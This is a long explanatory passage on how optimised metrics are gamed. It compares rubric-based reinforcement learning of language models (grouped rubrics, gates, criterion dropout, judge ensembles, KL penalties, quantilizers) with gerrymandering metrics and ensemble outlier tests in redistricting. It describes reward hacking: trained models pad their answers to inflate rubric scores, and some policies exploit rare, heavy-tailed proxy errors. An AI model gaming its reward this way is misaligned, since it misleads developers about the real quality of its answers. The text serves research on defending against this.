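*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a compromise called ProRubric. A language model sorts each medical checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, working out the cause and deciding what to do next. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that makes an answer fail the group whatever else it contains. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and doesn't trigger the failure clause. The earned weights are then added up.

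The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several rules while keeping the prompts and the training algorithm the same. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Reward | Doctors' separate criteria | Prompt-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| All-or-nothing groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
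| ProRubric with only one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of what the weighted sum had lost, which is good evidence that the combining rule itself caused some of the loss. With an eight-billion-parameter model, ProRubric scored 45.8 on the doctors' criteria and the weighted sum scored 29.5.

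Partial credit did about as well as all-or-nothing groups, and so did letting the judge read the whole checklist and give one score, so the results don't show that groups must be all-or-nothing. None of the better rules scores each criterion alone and adds up the results. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a single overall score is harder to trace back to particular criteria. With only one group, all the answers in a set received the same reward about two thirds of the time. This is close to the result of the simple calculation above and may explain the lower score on the prompt-specific criteria.

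Every trained model in the table still did much worse than the untrained one on the doctors' separate criteria. ProRubric adds up the group scores, so extra material can still raise the total, and answers from the model trained with it averaged about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Two judge models that were given no rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric training had helped. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's medical answers 33% of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred them 80% of the time.

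Regrouping helped less in science, where criteria often require an actual derivation. Changing only the rule for combining criteria recovered at most 3.2 points there, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

### Putting essential criteria first

A gate makes some criteria a condition for earning credit on others. In the chest-pain example, the model can still make up for missing heart advice by listing causes, but it can't make up for failing to mention the ambulance. *RUBAS* (2026) uses a similar rule to train AI agents to act safely. If an agent breaks one strict criterion, it gets a penalty score for that whole dimension of its behaviour.

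A strict ranking uses the second criterion only to break ties on the first. California's constitution lists its usual districting criteria in order of priority. Ranking works best when the top criteria are thresholds that many options pass. If the top criterion is a finely graded score, exact ties almost never happen, so the lower criteria rarely affect the choice.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, combined a gate with stricter checking for questions about images. Their rubrics separate essential criteria from additional ones. An answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Otherwise its reward is a weighted sum.

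A gate depends on the accuracy of its verifier, because one mistaken credit on an essential criterion can unlock all the others. Yu and colleagues therefore use ordinary programs wherever they can. A language model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a name, and a program compares it with the correct value. The language model is given neither the image nor the correct value, so it can't fill in what the answer left out. One answer about a power plant described at length how coal heats water but never named the boiler. An AI judge gave it full credit, but the language model found no value to extract, so the program gave it no credit.

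The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that handles images and text, on three datasets and compared their method with rewarding only the final answer. The average score over 15 benchmarks was 73.5 before training, between 76.4 and 77.4 with the final-answer reward, and between 77.7 and 78.2 with their method.

Yu and colleagues also wrote 1,000 faulty answers to test the verifier. Without the program check, the false-positive rate rose from 11.5% to 15.1% on answers that never stated a conclusion, and from 18.0% to 21.2% on answers designed to fool the verifier. This is direct experimental evidence that the program check helps, although the verifier still makes many mistakes with it. There is no such evidence for the gate, because they never trained a model with only the gate removed.

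Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, did compare gates with a plain sum, using the same rubrics, training data and judge. They marked which criteria depend on others. For instance, credit for using evidence should depend on whether the facts are right. A hard gate removes the dependent credit completely when the condition fails, while their soft gate, called GEAR, only reduces it:

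adjusted score = p × (c + (1 − c)λ)

Here p is the judge's score for the dependent criterion, c is the estimated probability that the condition holds, and λ is the share of credit that remains if the condition fails. λ is set to 0.6 for weak dependencies, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 where a criterion applies only under the condition. If the judge gives 0.9 for evidence but the facts have only a 10% chance of being right, a strong dependency lowers the score to 0.25.

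| Average over three benchmarks | Plain sum | Hard gate | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than no gate, probably because one mistaken verdict can wipe out credit that an answer deserved. In human-labelled cases, the hard gate kept 23% of the legitimate dependent credit and the soft gate kept 65%. In medicine, random links between criteria also did slightly worse than the plain sum, so the gain depends on marking the right dependencies. In blind comparisons, people preferred the soft gate's answers in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether the facts were correct.

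### Taking the worst score

With graded scores, a developer can also use the lowest one as the reward. An answer with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 then gets 0.2, and only improving the weakest part helps. But the model can let everything else fall to the same level at no cost. An answer that scores 0.6 on everything beats one with three perfect scores and a 0.5. The rule also gives great influence to whichever criterion the judge scores most harshly or erratically. (With yes-or-no verdicts, taking the lowest score is the same as requiring every criterion to hold.)

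In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models on the same task. They compared using a single model with cautious ways of combining several, such as taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed. The cautious rules reduced overoptimization, because an answer that one model scored too highly often didn't get an inflated score from another.

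Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles beat single reward models, and that they worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training. But some faults remained because every member rewarded them. A likely reason, given in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), is that developers often build all the members from the same base model.

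Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors matter. If J judges have equally large errors and the average correlation between those errors is ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error as much as this many independent judges would:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between judges is 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two. In tests with real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges.

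Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the judges' scores alone. When all the judges agree, they may all be right or all be making the same mistake, and only outside evidence can settle which. Disagreement can even be a good sign, since separate errors tend to cancel.

They then had a small model write 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems and used five judges to pick the best. The lowest-score rule picked a correct answer for 10.8% of the problems, the average for 10.0% and the best single judge for 7.5%. These differences are too small to show which rule is best, partly because only 41% of the problems had any correct answer to pick. Across all the judges, however, using five beat using one by an average of 2.8 percentage points.

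Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) took another approach in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. When a reward adds up several learned scores, raising any one of them past a certain point makes answers worse. They found that these points depend on how the scores are correlated, so a developer can't always find a safe level for each score separately. Their method adjusts each score's weight during training to keep the score near its limit. This prevents a model from raising one score indefinitely, but the developer needs some independent measure of quality to find the limits.

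### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang and colleagues used a simpler defence called Rubric Dropout. At each training step, the reward leaves out a newly chosen random share of each rubric's criteria. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns reward only some of the time.

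Leaving out criteria at random barely changes which answers the algorithm favours on average. If each criterion has a chance f of being left out, an answer's expected advantage over its group, before the usual rescaling, is multiplied by 1 − f. The random variation is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows down narrow tricks more than broad improvements, but they present this as a motivation rather than an established explanation.

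They trained three sizes of Qwen3 and had a stronger judge, not used in training, score the models' answers on separate benchmarks. The table shows the average score the judge gave late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Subject and model size | All criteria | About 30% left out | About 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
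| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Leaving out criteria mostly slowed the decline that comes with too much training. The largest model's best medical score was 31.2 with all the criteria and 31.5 with half of them left out, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would have gained little from leaving any out. In science, the model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with all the criteria and 16.4 points with half left out. In medicine, leaving out 60% gave slightly worse results than leaving out none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what matters.

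Many rubrics contain near-duplicate criteria. If each of two near-duplicates is independently left out half the time, both are left out only 25% of the time, and otherwise at least one still rewards the same trick. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and leaving them out together. In their main comparison, this raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The opposite strategy, giving more weight to the criteria on which a prompt's answers differed most, scored 27.0 in medicine, below the 28.2 for ordinary training.

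These results come from one training run per setting, except for the four-billion-parameter medical model with independent dropout at 50%, which the researchers trained twice. Its late scores were 26.2 and 23.1, a difference as large as the gain in the table. The advantage of grouping similar criteria also reverses for this model in the earlier pair of runs (25.1 with grouping and 26.2 without). The pattern across sizes and subjects is encouraging, but the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

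### Groups that no criterion names

All these rules work with the criteria on the list. Research on fair classifiers shows how a system can pass every listed check exactly and still fail badly on a combination that nobody listed. Suppose a lender's applicants are half men and half women, half of each sex is under 40, and the lender approves these shares:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
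| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lender can treat men and women equally overall, and the two age groups equally overall, yet reject every woman under 40. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) call this "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. It can happen by accident as well as on purpose. Even a strict rule that every listed group must be treated equally does not prevent it, because women under 40 are not a listed group.

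They propose checking a large collection of subgroups, such as every group that a simple formula over the protected attributes can describe. For each subgroup, they multiply its share of the population by the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate, and require the result to stay below a limit. For women under 40, this gives 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. The weighting keeps tiny groups from producing false alarms, but it allows severe mistreatment of a very small group. A group with 1% of the applicants and no approvals would score only 0.005.

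Checking every subgroup one by one soon becomes impractical. Twenty yes-or-no attributes, each of which a description can require, exclude or ignore, produce about 3.5 billion combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation is as hard as finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance, a standard machine-learning problem. No known method solves that problem efficiently in every case, even for fairly simple families of rules.

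In practice, they train the classifier against a fast approximate search. An auditor looks for the worst-treated subgroup, the learner adjusts the classifier, and the two steps repeat. Kearns and colleagues tested this on four real datasets in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2019) and found that it greatly improved fairness with a mild loss of accuracy. Classifiers that only had to treat the listed groups equally still treated some subgroups very unequally. But an approximate search can miss violations, so a classifier that passes it may still be unfair.

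A similar search could look for kinds of prompts on which a rubric-trained model does badly. Yang and colleagues broke down their results by the benchmarks' own categories, which is closer to checking only the listed groups.

### What makes a combination hard to game

A combination is harder to game when its criteria fail independently. Suppose three checks each pass a bad answer 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three pass it 2.7% of the time, but if they share the same blind spot, all three pass it 30% of the time. Utah's two symmetry metrics shared such a blind spot. Independence is the property with the best experimental support, mainly from work on ensembles, and results on near-duplicate criteria are consistent with this. Even checks that seem independent on ordinary answers may fail together after training, because an optimizer in effect searches for bad answers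 that pass all of them.

It also helps if gaming one criterion makes another worse. In Ryu and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence reward, padding that raises coverage of the checklist lowers the share of sentences that pass. The reward's large gains are strong support for this approach from one experiment, but the reward also checked facts, so the conflict between criteria can't explain all of the gains. ProRubric's failure clauses have a similar purpose. Before training, they changed the effect of recommending a needless high-risk test from a 0.3-point gain to a 5.8-point loss. But removing most of the clauses before training lowered the final score on the doctors' criteria by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

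The criteria should also cover the qualities that compete for the same resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem supports this in theory, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows the competition in rubric rewards. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the medical reward by 22.7 points, while in every subject it lowered a separate score for avoiding redundancy by 25 to 38 points. The evidence that naming the missing quality solves the problem is much weaker, since Ryu and colleagues had mixed results when they simply added general criteria for necessity and correctness to each rubric.

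## Comparing a result with neutral alternatives

A score such as the efficiency gap cannot show whether a plan's tilt comes from the mapmaker or from where voters live. To separate the two, researchers compare the plan with an ensemble, a collection of many other plans drawn under the same rules but without regard to party. If almost every plan in the ensemble favours the mapmaker's party less, geography alone is unlikely to explain the tilt. This check is called an outlier test, and experts used versions of it against the maps in Pennsylvania and Ohio.

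In *Geometry, Inference, Complexity, and Democracy*, Ellenberg (2020) argues that this is the right comparison because the opposite of a gerrymander is a map that nobody gerrymandered, whatever share of seats it gives each party. In the nine-precinct state, the ensemble can include all ten plans. The row plan gives most of the seats to the party with fewer precincts, but it is typical because four of the ten plans have that result.

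### A random walk over plans

A real state has too many possible plans to list. Wisconsin has 6,672 wards to divide among 99 Assembly districts. Assigning each ward at random would produce districts made of scattered pieces, and no known method can efficiently choose among contiguous plans with equal probability, even for two districts. Most mathematicians who study the problem therefore use a random walk, in which a program starts from one plan and changes it a little at each step. The walk is a Markov chain because the next plan depends only on the present one.

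The simplest change is a flip, which moves one precinct across a district line. Duchin used flips in Pennsylvania. A walk made of flips can take millions of steps to reach a compact plan that differs much from the first. In the nine-precinct state, the walk can't move at all, because any flip leaves one district with four precincts and another with two.

A recombination step, as in Borodin and colleagues' searches, redraws two neighbouring districts at once. The program merges them and draws a random spanning tree, a set of links between adjacent precincts that connects every precinct in the merged area without forming a loop. Cutting any link splits the area into two connected pieces. The program looks for a cut that divides the population about equally, and the two pieces become the new districts. If no cut works, it draws another tree.

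If the program merges the top two rows of the nine-precinct grid, the six merged precincts have 15 spanning trees. Cutting one link splits nine of these trees into two groups of three precincts. Three of the nine restore the two rows, and the other six produce L-shaped districts. The program can get from the row plan to the column plan in three recombination steps.

Spanning trees also favour compact districts. According to Ellenberg, picking at random from all the ways to split an area in two, with each equally likely, would usually produce a long, winding border, while cutting a tree tends to produce a short one. DeFord and colleagues report that a laptop can run tens of thousands of recombination steps in a few hours to a few days, and that the resulting ensembles pass many quality checks.

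If a walk runs long enough, the probability of finding it at each plan usually settles into a fixed pattern called the stationary distribution. This distribution may make some plans much more likely than others, so an ensemble depends on the design of the walk as well as on the law. For the original recombination step, the stationary distribution is hard to describe. *Spanning Trees and Redistricting* (2022) introduced a version of the step whose stationary distribution is known. It also counted at least 11 court cases since the 2020 census that had used ensemble evidence.

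### A theorem about a plan's own walk

Researchers can rarely prove how long a walk must run before its plans are representative. *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing* (Chikina, Frieze and Pegden, 2016) presents a test that does not require this proof. The test starts the walk at the suspect plan and checks whether that plan stands out among those the walk visits.

The chain must be reversible, which means that a walk starting from the stationary distribution has the same probabilities read forwards or backwards. Each plan gets a label, such as its mean-median difference, with lower values for plans that favour the mapmaker's party more. On a walk of k steps, the starting plan is an ε-outlier if at most ε(k + 1) of the k + 1 plans, counting itself, have a label as low as its own. If the starting plan comes from the stationary distribution, then

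probability that it is an ε-outlier on its own walk ≤ √(2ε)

For ε = 0.00125, the bound is √0.0025, or 0.05, so a plan must rank among the most extreme 1 in 800 plans on its own walk to be significant at the usual 5% level. Duchin used the same formula for Pennsylvania, where one plan in 2 million gives √(2/2,000,000), or 0.1%.

The proof uses two independent walks of k steps from the same random plan. Because the chain is reversible, reversing one walk and joining it to the other gives an ordinary walk of 2k steps with the plan in the middle. This walk contains k + 1 stretches of k + 1 plans that include the middle plan, each time in a different position. If the middle plan is an ε-outlier on the whole walk, it is a 2ε-outlier in every stretch. At most a fraction 2ε of the positions in a stretch can hold such outliers, and all stretches have the same probability distribution, so the middle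 plan is an ε-outlier on the whole walk with probability at most 2ε. Now let p be the probability that a random plan is an ε-outlier on a single walk. The plan is an ε-outlier on both independent walks with probability at least p², and it is then also an ε-outlier on the joined walk, so p² is at most 2ε.

Chikina, Frieze and colleagues (2019), in *Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests*, later separated how unusual a plan is from how sure an analyst can be that it is unusual. They rank all plans by how likely a walk starting from each plan is to flag that plan, and call a plan an (ε, α)-outlier if it is in the top fraction α of the ranking. For a plan outside that fraction, the probability that m independent walks all flag it is at most (2ε/α)^(m/2). If ε is one in a million, α is one in a thousand and m is ten, that bound is about 3 in 100 trillion.

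### Wisconsin's Assembly map

*Evaluating Partisan Gerrymandering in Wisconsin* (Herschlag, Ravier and Mattingly, 2017) uses a full ensemble to examine the 99-seat Assembly map that Republican legislators enacted in 2011. The researchers generated 19,184 plans, favouring those that had compact districts and equal populations, split few counties and complied with the Voting Rights Act. They then applied the votes from the 2012, 2014 and 2016 Assembly elections. Many races had only one major-party candidate, so they had to use other elections to estimate the votes in 27% of wards for 2012 and 49% for 2016.

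With the 2012 votes, the most common result in the ensemble was 55 Republican seats, but the enacted map gave Republicans 60. Under most of the neutral plans, Republicans needed only 47% to 49% of the vote to win 50 seats, so those plans favoured them too. Geography therefore explains part of the Republican majority, and the enacted map added about five seats.

With the votes from 2014 and 2016, when Republicans did better, the enacted map's seat count was well within the typical range. It became unusual when Herschlag and colleagues shifted votes towards Democrats by the same amount in every district. As the Republican vote share fell from 51% to 48%, Republicans kept about 60 seats under the enacted map but lost seats under the typical plan. Measured across a range of such shifts, the enacted map was more biased towards Republicans than over 99% of the ensemble, whichever of the three elections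 they started from. A larger ensemble of 84,500 plans gave the same results.

The walk-based test also supports this finding. *An analysis of the Act 43 Wisconsin Assembly district map* (Chikina, Frieze and Pegden, 2018) used walks of roughly a trillion plans and reports p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0008, depending on the rules for shape, counties and districts with large minority populations. Support from two methods and several sets of votes makes the finding much stronger than one based on a single unusual seat count.

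### Choosing what counts as unusual

An outlier test is itself a specification, because someone has to choose the election data, the statistic and the reference distribution. In Wisconsin, a rule based only on seat counts under the 2014 or 2016 votes would have passed the map, although the map's main effect was to protect the Republican majority in a bad year for the party. *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025), an ensemble study of New Hampshire, also found that the choice of election data has large effects.

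In *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering*, Clark, Glenn and colleagues (2025) measured how often the (ε, α) test catches deliberately biased plans. They used programs to push North Carolina congressional plans towards extreme values of five statistics, using presidential votes from 2012 and 2016. They then sampled 100 plans from each run and tested them on the statistic that run had targeted.

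| Statistic | Share of biased plans the test caught |
|---|---|
| Partisan Gini | 98% |
| Efficiency gap | 76% |
| Mean-median difference | 62% |
| Number of safe seats | 10% |
| Partisan bias | 0.5% |

The partisan Gini score measures how differently the map treats the two parties, averaged over every possible share of the vote. In samples of neutral plans, the test wrongly flagged 2% on the efficiency gap and none on the other statistics. Some of the "biased" plans may have come from early in a run, before the bias was large, so the catch rates could be too low.

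Clark and colleagues suggest that the test works poorly for safe seats and partisan bias because both change in steps. Moving one precinct seldom changes the number of safe seats, so a gerrymander ties with most of its neighbours and doesn't count as an outlier. The test is therefore weakest on the kind of result that parties and courts care about most. Statistics that change with every precinct suit the test better, but Ratliff and colleagues found that one of them, the mean-median difference, is a poor guide to seats.

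The sharpest dispute was over the reference distribution. Wesley Pegden, who helped prove the theorem, testified against Pennsylvania's 2011 map, calling it an extreme outlier among all possible plans. In *Expert Report of Wendy K. Tam Cho* (Cho, 2017), an expert for the defence replied that the comparison plans did not follow the same rules as the map. The map kept 97.3% of municipalities whole and mostly kept incumbents out of each other's districts, but Pegden's program ignored both aims. The program also let district populations differ by 1% or 2%, while the map's were within one person of each other. Cho acknowledged that the results stayed highly significant as Pegden tightened his rules, though they weakened.

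The point about municipalities is serious. *Untangling the Dueling Expert Witnesses* (2022) notes that Pennsylvania has 2,570 municipalities and only 67 counties, so limiting municipal splits restricts an ensemble much more than limiting county splits. Cho's point about incumbents is more debatable, because a comparison that protects the same incumbents as the map could treat part of a gerrymander as a neutral rule.

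Cho also objected that a walk from the enacted map explores only plans near it. Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo illustrated this in *Understanding Significance Tests from a Non-Mixing Markov Chain for Partisan Gerrymandering Claims* with 25 Florida precincts, which have 927 feasible three-district plans. One flip walk of 10,000 steps visited 486 of them. Another moved back and forth between two, because no single flip from either led to a third feasible plan. A plan can therefore look extreme compared with the plans on its own walk but ordinary among all 927, or the reverse.

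Chikina and colleagues answered in *Understanding Our Markov Chain Significance Test* (2019) that their test was different from the one their critics preferred, as they had said from the start. The critics replied that they did not dispute the mathematics. The theorem holds even if the walk can't reach most plans, so a random legal plan would rarely fail the test. But failing it means that small changes quickly make the map less biased, not that the map is among the most biased possible. Pegden's phrase about extreme outliers among all possible plans made these two claims easy to confuse.

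A dishonest analyst could also choose the reference distribution to get a particular verdict. *Complexity and Geometry of Sampling Connected Graph Partitions* (2019) warns that it is easy to invent a distribution that makes any given plan an outlier, though that distribution might not reflect real districting principles. According to the same paper, it is still a hypothesis that extreme outliers stay extreme under every reasonable sampling method.

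### Passing a ban on outliers

If a state banned outliers, a mapmaker could generate an ensemble of neutral plans and pick the most favourable plan that still counted as typical. In Wisconsin, most of the neutral plans fell within a range of three to five seats, and the full range was as wide as ten. A ban would have cut the range available to the mapmaker by about half or more, but a few seats can decide who controls a chamber.

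The typical plan can also be very lopsided. *Gerrymandering metrics* (2018) considers a state where every district in every plan in the ensemble splits 60 to 40, so a plan that gives one party every seat counts as completely normal. A ban on outliers can even exclude proportional plans. In Ellenberg's example, a Massachusetts congressional map with a proportional result would be an extreme outlier.

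*Meddling Metrics* (Brubach, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2020) describes how a party can change what counts as an outlier. In the paper's game, the majority party draws a map, everyone votes, the winner draws another map, and everyone votes again. The law bans a map if too few of the legal maps would give the majority party the same number of seats, based on the previous election.

Their smallest example is a three-by-three grid in which the minority party has the top row and the majority party has the other six voters. If each column is a district, the majority party wins all three seats. The other nine plans give it two, so the column plan is an outlier and the law bans it. In the first election, a majority-party voter in the middle column votes for the other side, in a district that the party wins anyway. The middle column now seems to favour the minority party, and the column plan seems to give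 the majority party only two seats, so it becomes legal. The party adopts it, votes honestly and wins three. It takes five seats over the two elections, where honest voting would have brought four. (Under some starting plans it needs two such voters, because the minority party could otherwise counter the trick.)

Brubach and colleagues then tried every way to place 15 majority and 10 minority voters on a 5×5 grid, about 3.27 million in all. They banned any seat count that fewer than 2% of the 4,006 possible plans produced. In roughly half of the arrangements, the majority party could win all five seats with 60% of the votes and without strategic voting, because plans with that result weren't rare enough to ban. In most of the others, strategic voting gained it a seat. In fewer than 200,000 arrangements, the program found no way to gain one.

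They also found a strategy in real votes from North Carolina. A panel of retired judges had drawn a hypothetical map with nine Republican districts out of 13, while the legislature's 2016 map had ten and was an outlier. If all the Republicans in certain precincts had voted Democratic under the judges' map, the Republican Party would have lost no seats, and the 2016 map would have seemed to have only nine Republican districts, a normal number in the ensemble.

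The North Carolina example does not allow the Democrats to respond, and no party can control its voters this closely, as Brubach and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a party might get a weaker version of the effect by choosing where to encourage turnout, and that data from several elections, especially statewide ones, would be harder to manipulate. The more realistic danger is that the ban allows a lopsided plan without any trick, as on the 5×5 grid.

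Another defence is to leave votes out of the test, so that strategic voting can't affect it. In *Implications of Distance over Redistricting Maps*, Esmaeili, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2022) measure how far a map is from the centre of a large ensemble by comparing which precincts share a district. The disputed maps they examined from North Carolina and Pennsylvania were at least as far from the centre as 99% of the ensemble, and the replacement maps were much closer. However, this measure would flag an unusual fair map as readily as an unusual unfair one.

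### Keeping a model near a reference policy

AI developers also use a kind of typicality to limit what an optimizer can do. They reward the new policy π for a high proxy reward r̃ and penalise it for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before the current round of training:

maximize average r̃ − β × KL(π ‖ reference)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. The best policy under this rule multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r̃/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If 10% of the reference model's answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the share of rewarded answers rises to 23% when β is 1 and to 86% when β is 0.25.

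The penalty slows overoptimization but may not achieve more of the goal for a given proxy score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. At a given distance from the reference, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the large model's score. It worked much like stopping training earlier, although they cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

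Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a firmer limit. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible answers by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. No answer can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. So for any hidden cost that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ expected cost under the reference / q

If one in 1,000 reference answers contains a dangerous error that the proxy misses, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of making that error in any answer. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the error is. But at q = 0.001 the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. Choosing the best of n answers has a similar guarantee, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely.

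### Rare answers with huge rewards

A KL penalty sets no such limit on individual answers. Suppose the proxy's error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t of at least 1. One reference answer in a trillion then has an error above a million. A policy could give such an answer once in every 1,000 responses and otherwise behave exactly like the reference. The proxy's average error would rise from 2 to about 2,000, and all of that error would count as reward, but the policy's KL divergence from the reference would be tiny.

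| Measure of change | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Rare-error policy |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 9 | about 1 million |
| Largest increase in an answer's probability | 10 times | about 1 billion times |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls slowly with their size, some policy gets an arbitrarily high reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy and is no more useful than it. If that probability falls faster and errors don't depend on an answer's true value, the penalty can work well. In the example above, if the error exceeded t with probability e^(−t), the same trick would raise the average error only from 1 to about 1.03.

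The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, so this failure may not be common in practice so far. Training also can't reinforce an answer the model never gives.

The chi-squared divergence in the table squares the change in each answer's probability, so it reacts strongly when a rare answer becomes common. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies*, show why that helps. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of ρ, above zero, under the reference policy. With gains measured in standard deviations under that policy,

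true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × chi-squared divergence)) / ρ

If ρ is 0.5 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, a divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.27. With a divergence of 4, the bound falls to −1.46, so the same proxy gain could come with a large true loss. For tasks with many steps, the researchers compare how often the two policies reach each situation, not only how they act in it, because small changes in behaviour can lead an agent into very different situations.

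Penalties based on this measure reduced reward hacking more effectively than the usual KL penalty in four realistic settings, including language model training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* later extended the approach by training the system to do well under the least favorable reward function that fits the assumed correlation. Both methods depend on a correlation that developers can only estimate, using answers whose true value they can judge some other way.

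### When a good answer is atypical

Neutral alternatives are a better standard for maps than for a model's answers. A state loses little by rejecting a map whose partisan result almost no neutral plan produces, unless it wants a proportional result that its geography makes rare. But a developer trains a model to do things the reference model seldom does. If the reference solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can solve it at most once in 100, because the guarantee that limits hidden harm limits success by the same factor. To solve the problem 90% of the time, a policy needs a KL divergence from the reference of at least 5.9, far more than that of the rare-error policy in the table.

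The reference policy isn't neutral either. Researchers can leave party out of the rules they use to generate an ensemble of districting plans, but a reference policy already has faults, and keeping a new policy close to it preserves them.

The right distance also seems to depend on the task. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a strict limit on change might have prevented some of the harm that rubric training did to medical answers, but it would probably also have prevented much of the improvement in writing.

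## Judging intent, changing who decides and revising the criteria

Comparing a map with neutral alternatives can show that it is unusual, but not what its drafters wanted. Some courts therefore judge purpose directly. States can also take map-drawing away from the party that would benefit, and people who write criteria can revise them after seeing how others get around them.

### Evidence of purpose

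Drafters sometimes explain their purpose openly, as they did with both maps in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019). In 2016, North Carolina's Republican legislators told their mapmaker to keep the state's House delegation at ten Republicans and three Democrats, and their committee adopted "Partisan Advantage" as a written criterion. One of its chairmen, David Lewis, said he had aimed for ten seats because he did not believe a map with 11 was possible. (Computer searches later found many.)

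In 2011, Maryland Democrats set out to win seven of the state's eight congressional seats, one more than they held. To equalize population, they needed to remove only about 10,000 people from the Sixth District. They moved about 360,000 out and 350,000 in, and Democrats won a seat that Republicans had held for nearly two decades.

Federal trial courts struck down both maps, using much the same three-part test. Challengers had to prove that the drafters' main purpose was to entrench their own party by diluting the other side's votes, and that the map did so substantially. If they succeeded, the state could still save the map by giving a legitimate, nonpartisan reason for it. The judges relied on the drafters' own statements, on changes that no other rule required, and in North Carolina on outlier evidence.

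### Why the Supreme Court refused to judge it

Chief Justice John Roberts did not dispute that the maps were highly partisan. He wrote for the majority that seeking partisan advantage, unlike racial discrimination, is a permissible aim because the Constitution leaves districting to politicians, and that it does not become unlawful by being the main aim. Courts would therefore have to decide when partisanship had gone too far, and he found no standard in the Constitution for deciding that.

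Judges would first need to decide what makes a map fair, and the possible standards conflict. If most districts are competitive, a party with a small statewide lead can win nearly all of them. Giving each party a suitable number of safe seats requires packing and cracking, and leaves many voters without a real contest. Traditional rules such as compactness can also favour one party. Roberts also doubted that judges could predict how long an advantage would last. The Court rejected a challenge to Pennsylvania's map in 2004, when Republicans held 12 of the 19 seats, and two years later Democrats won 11.

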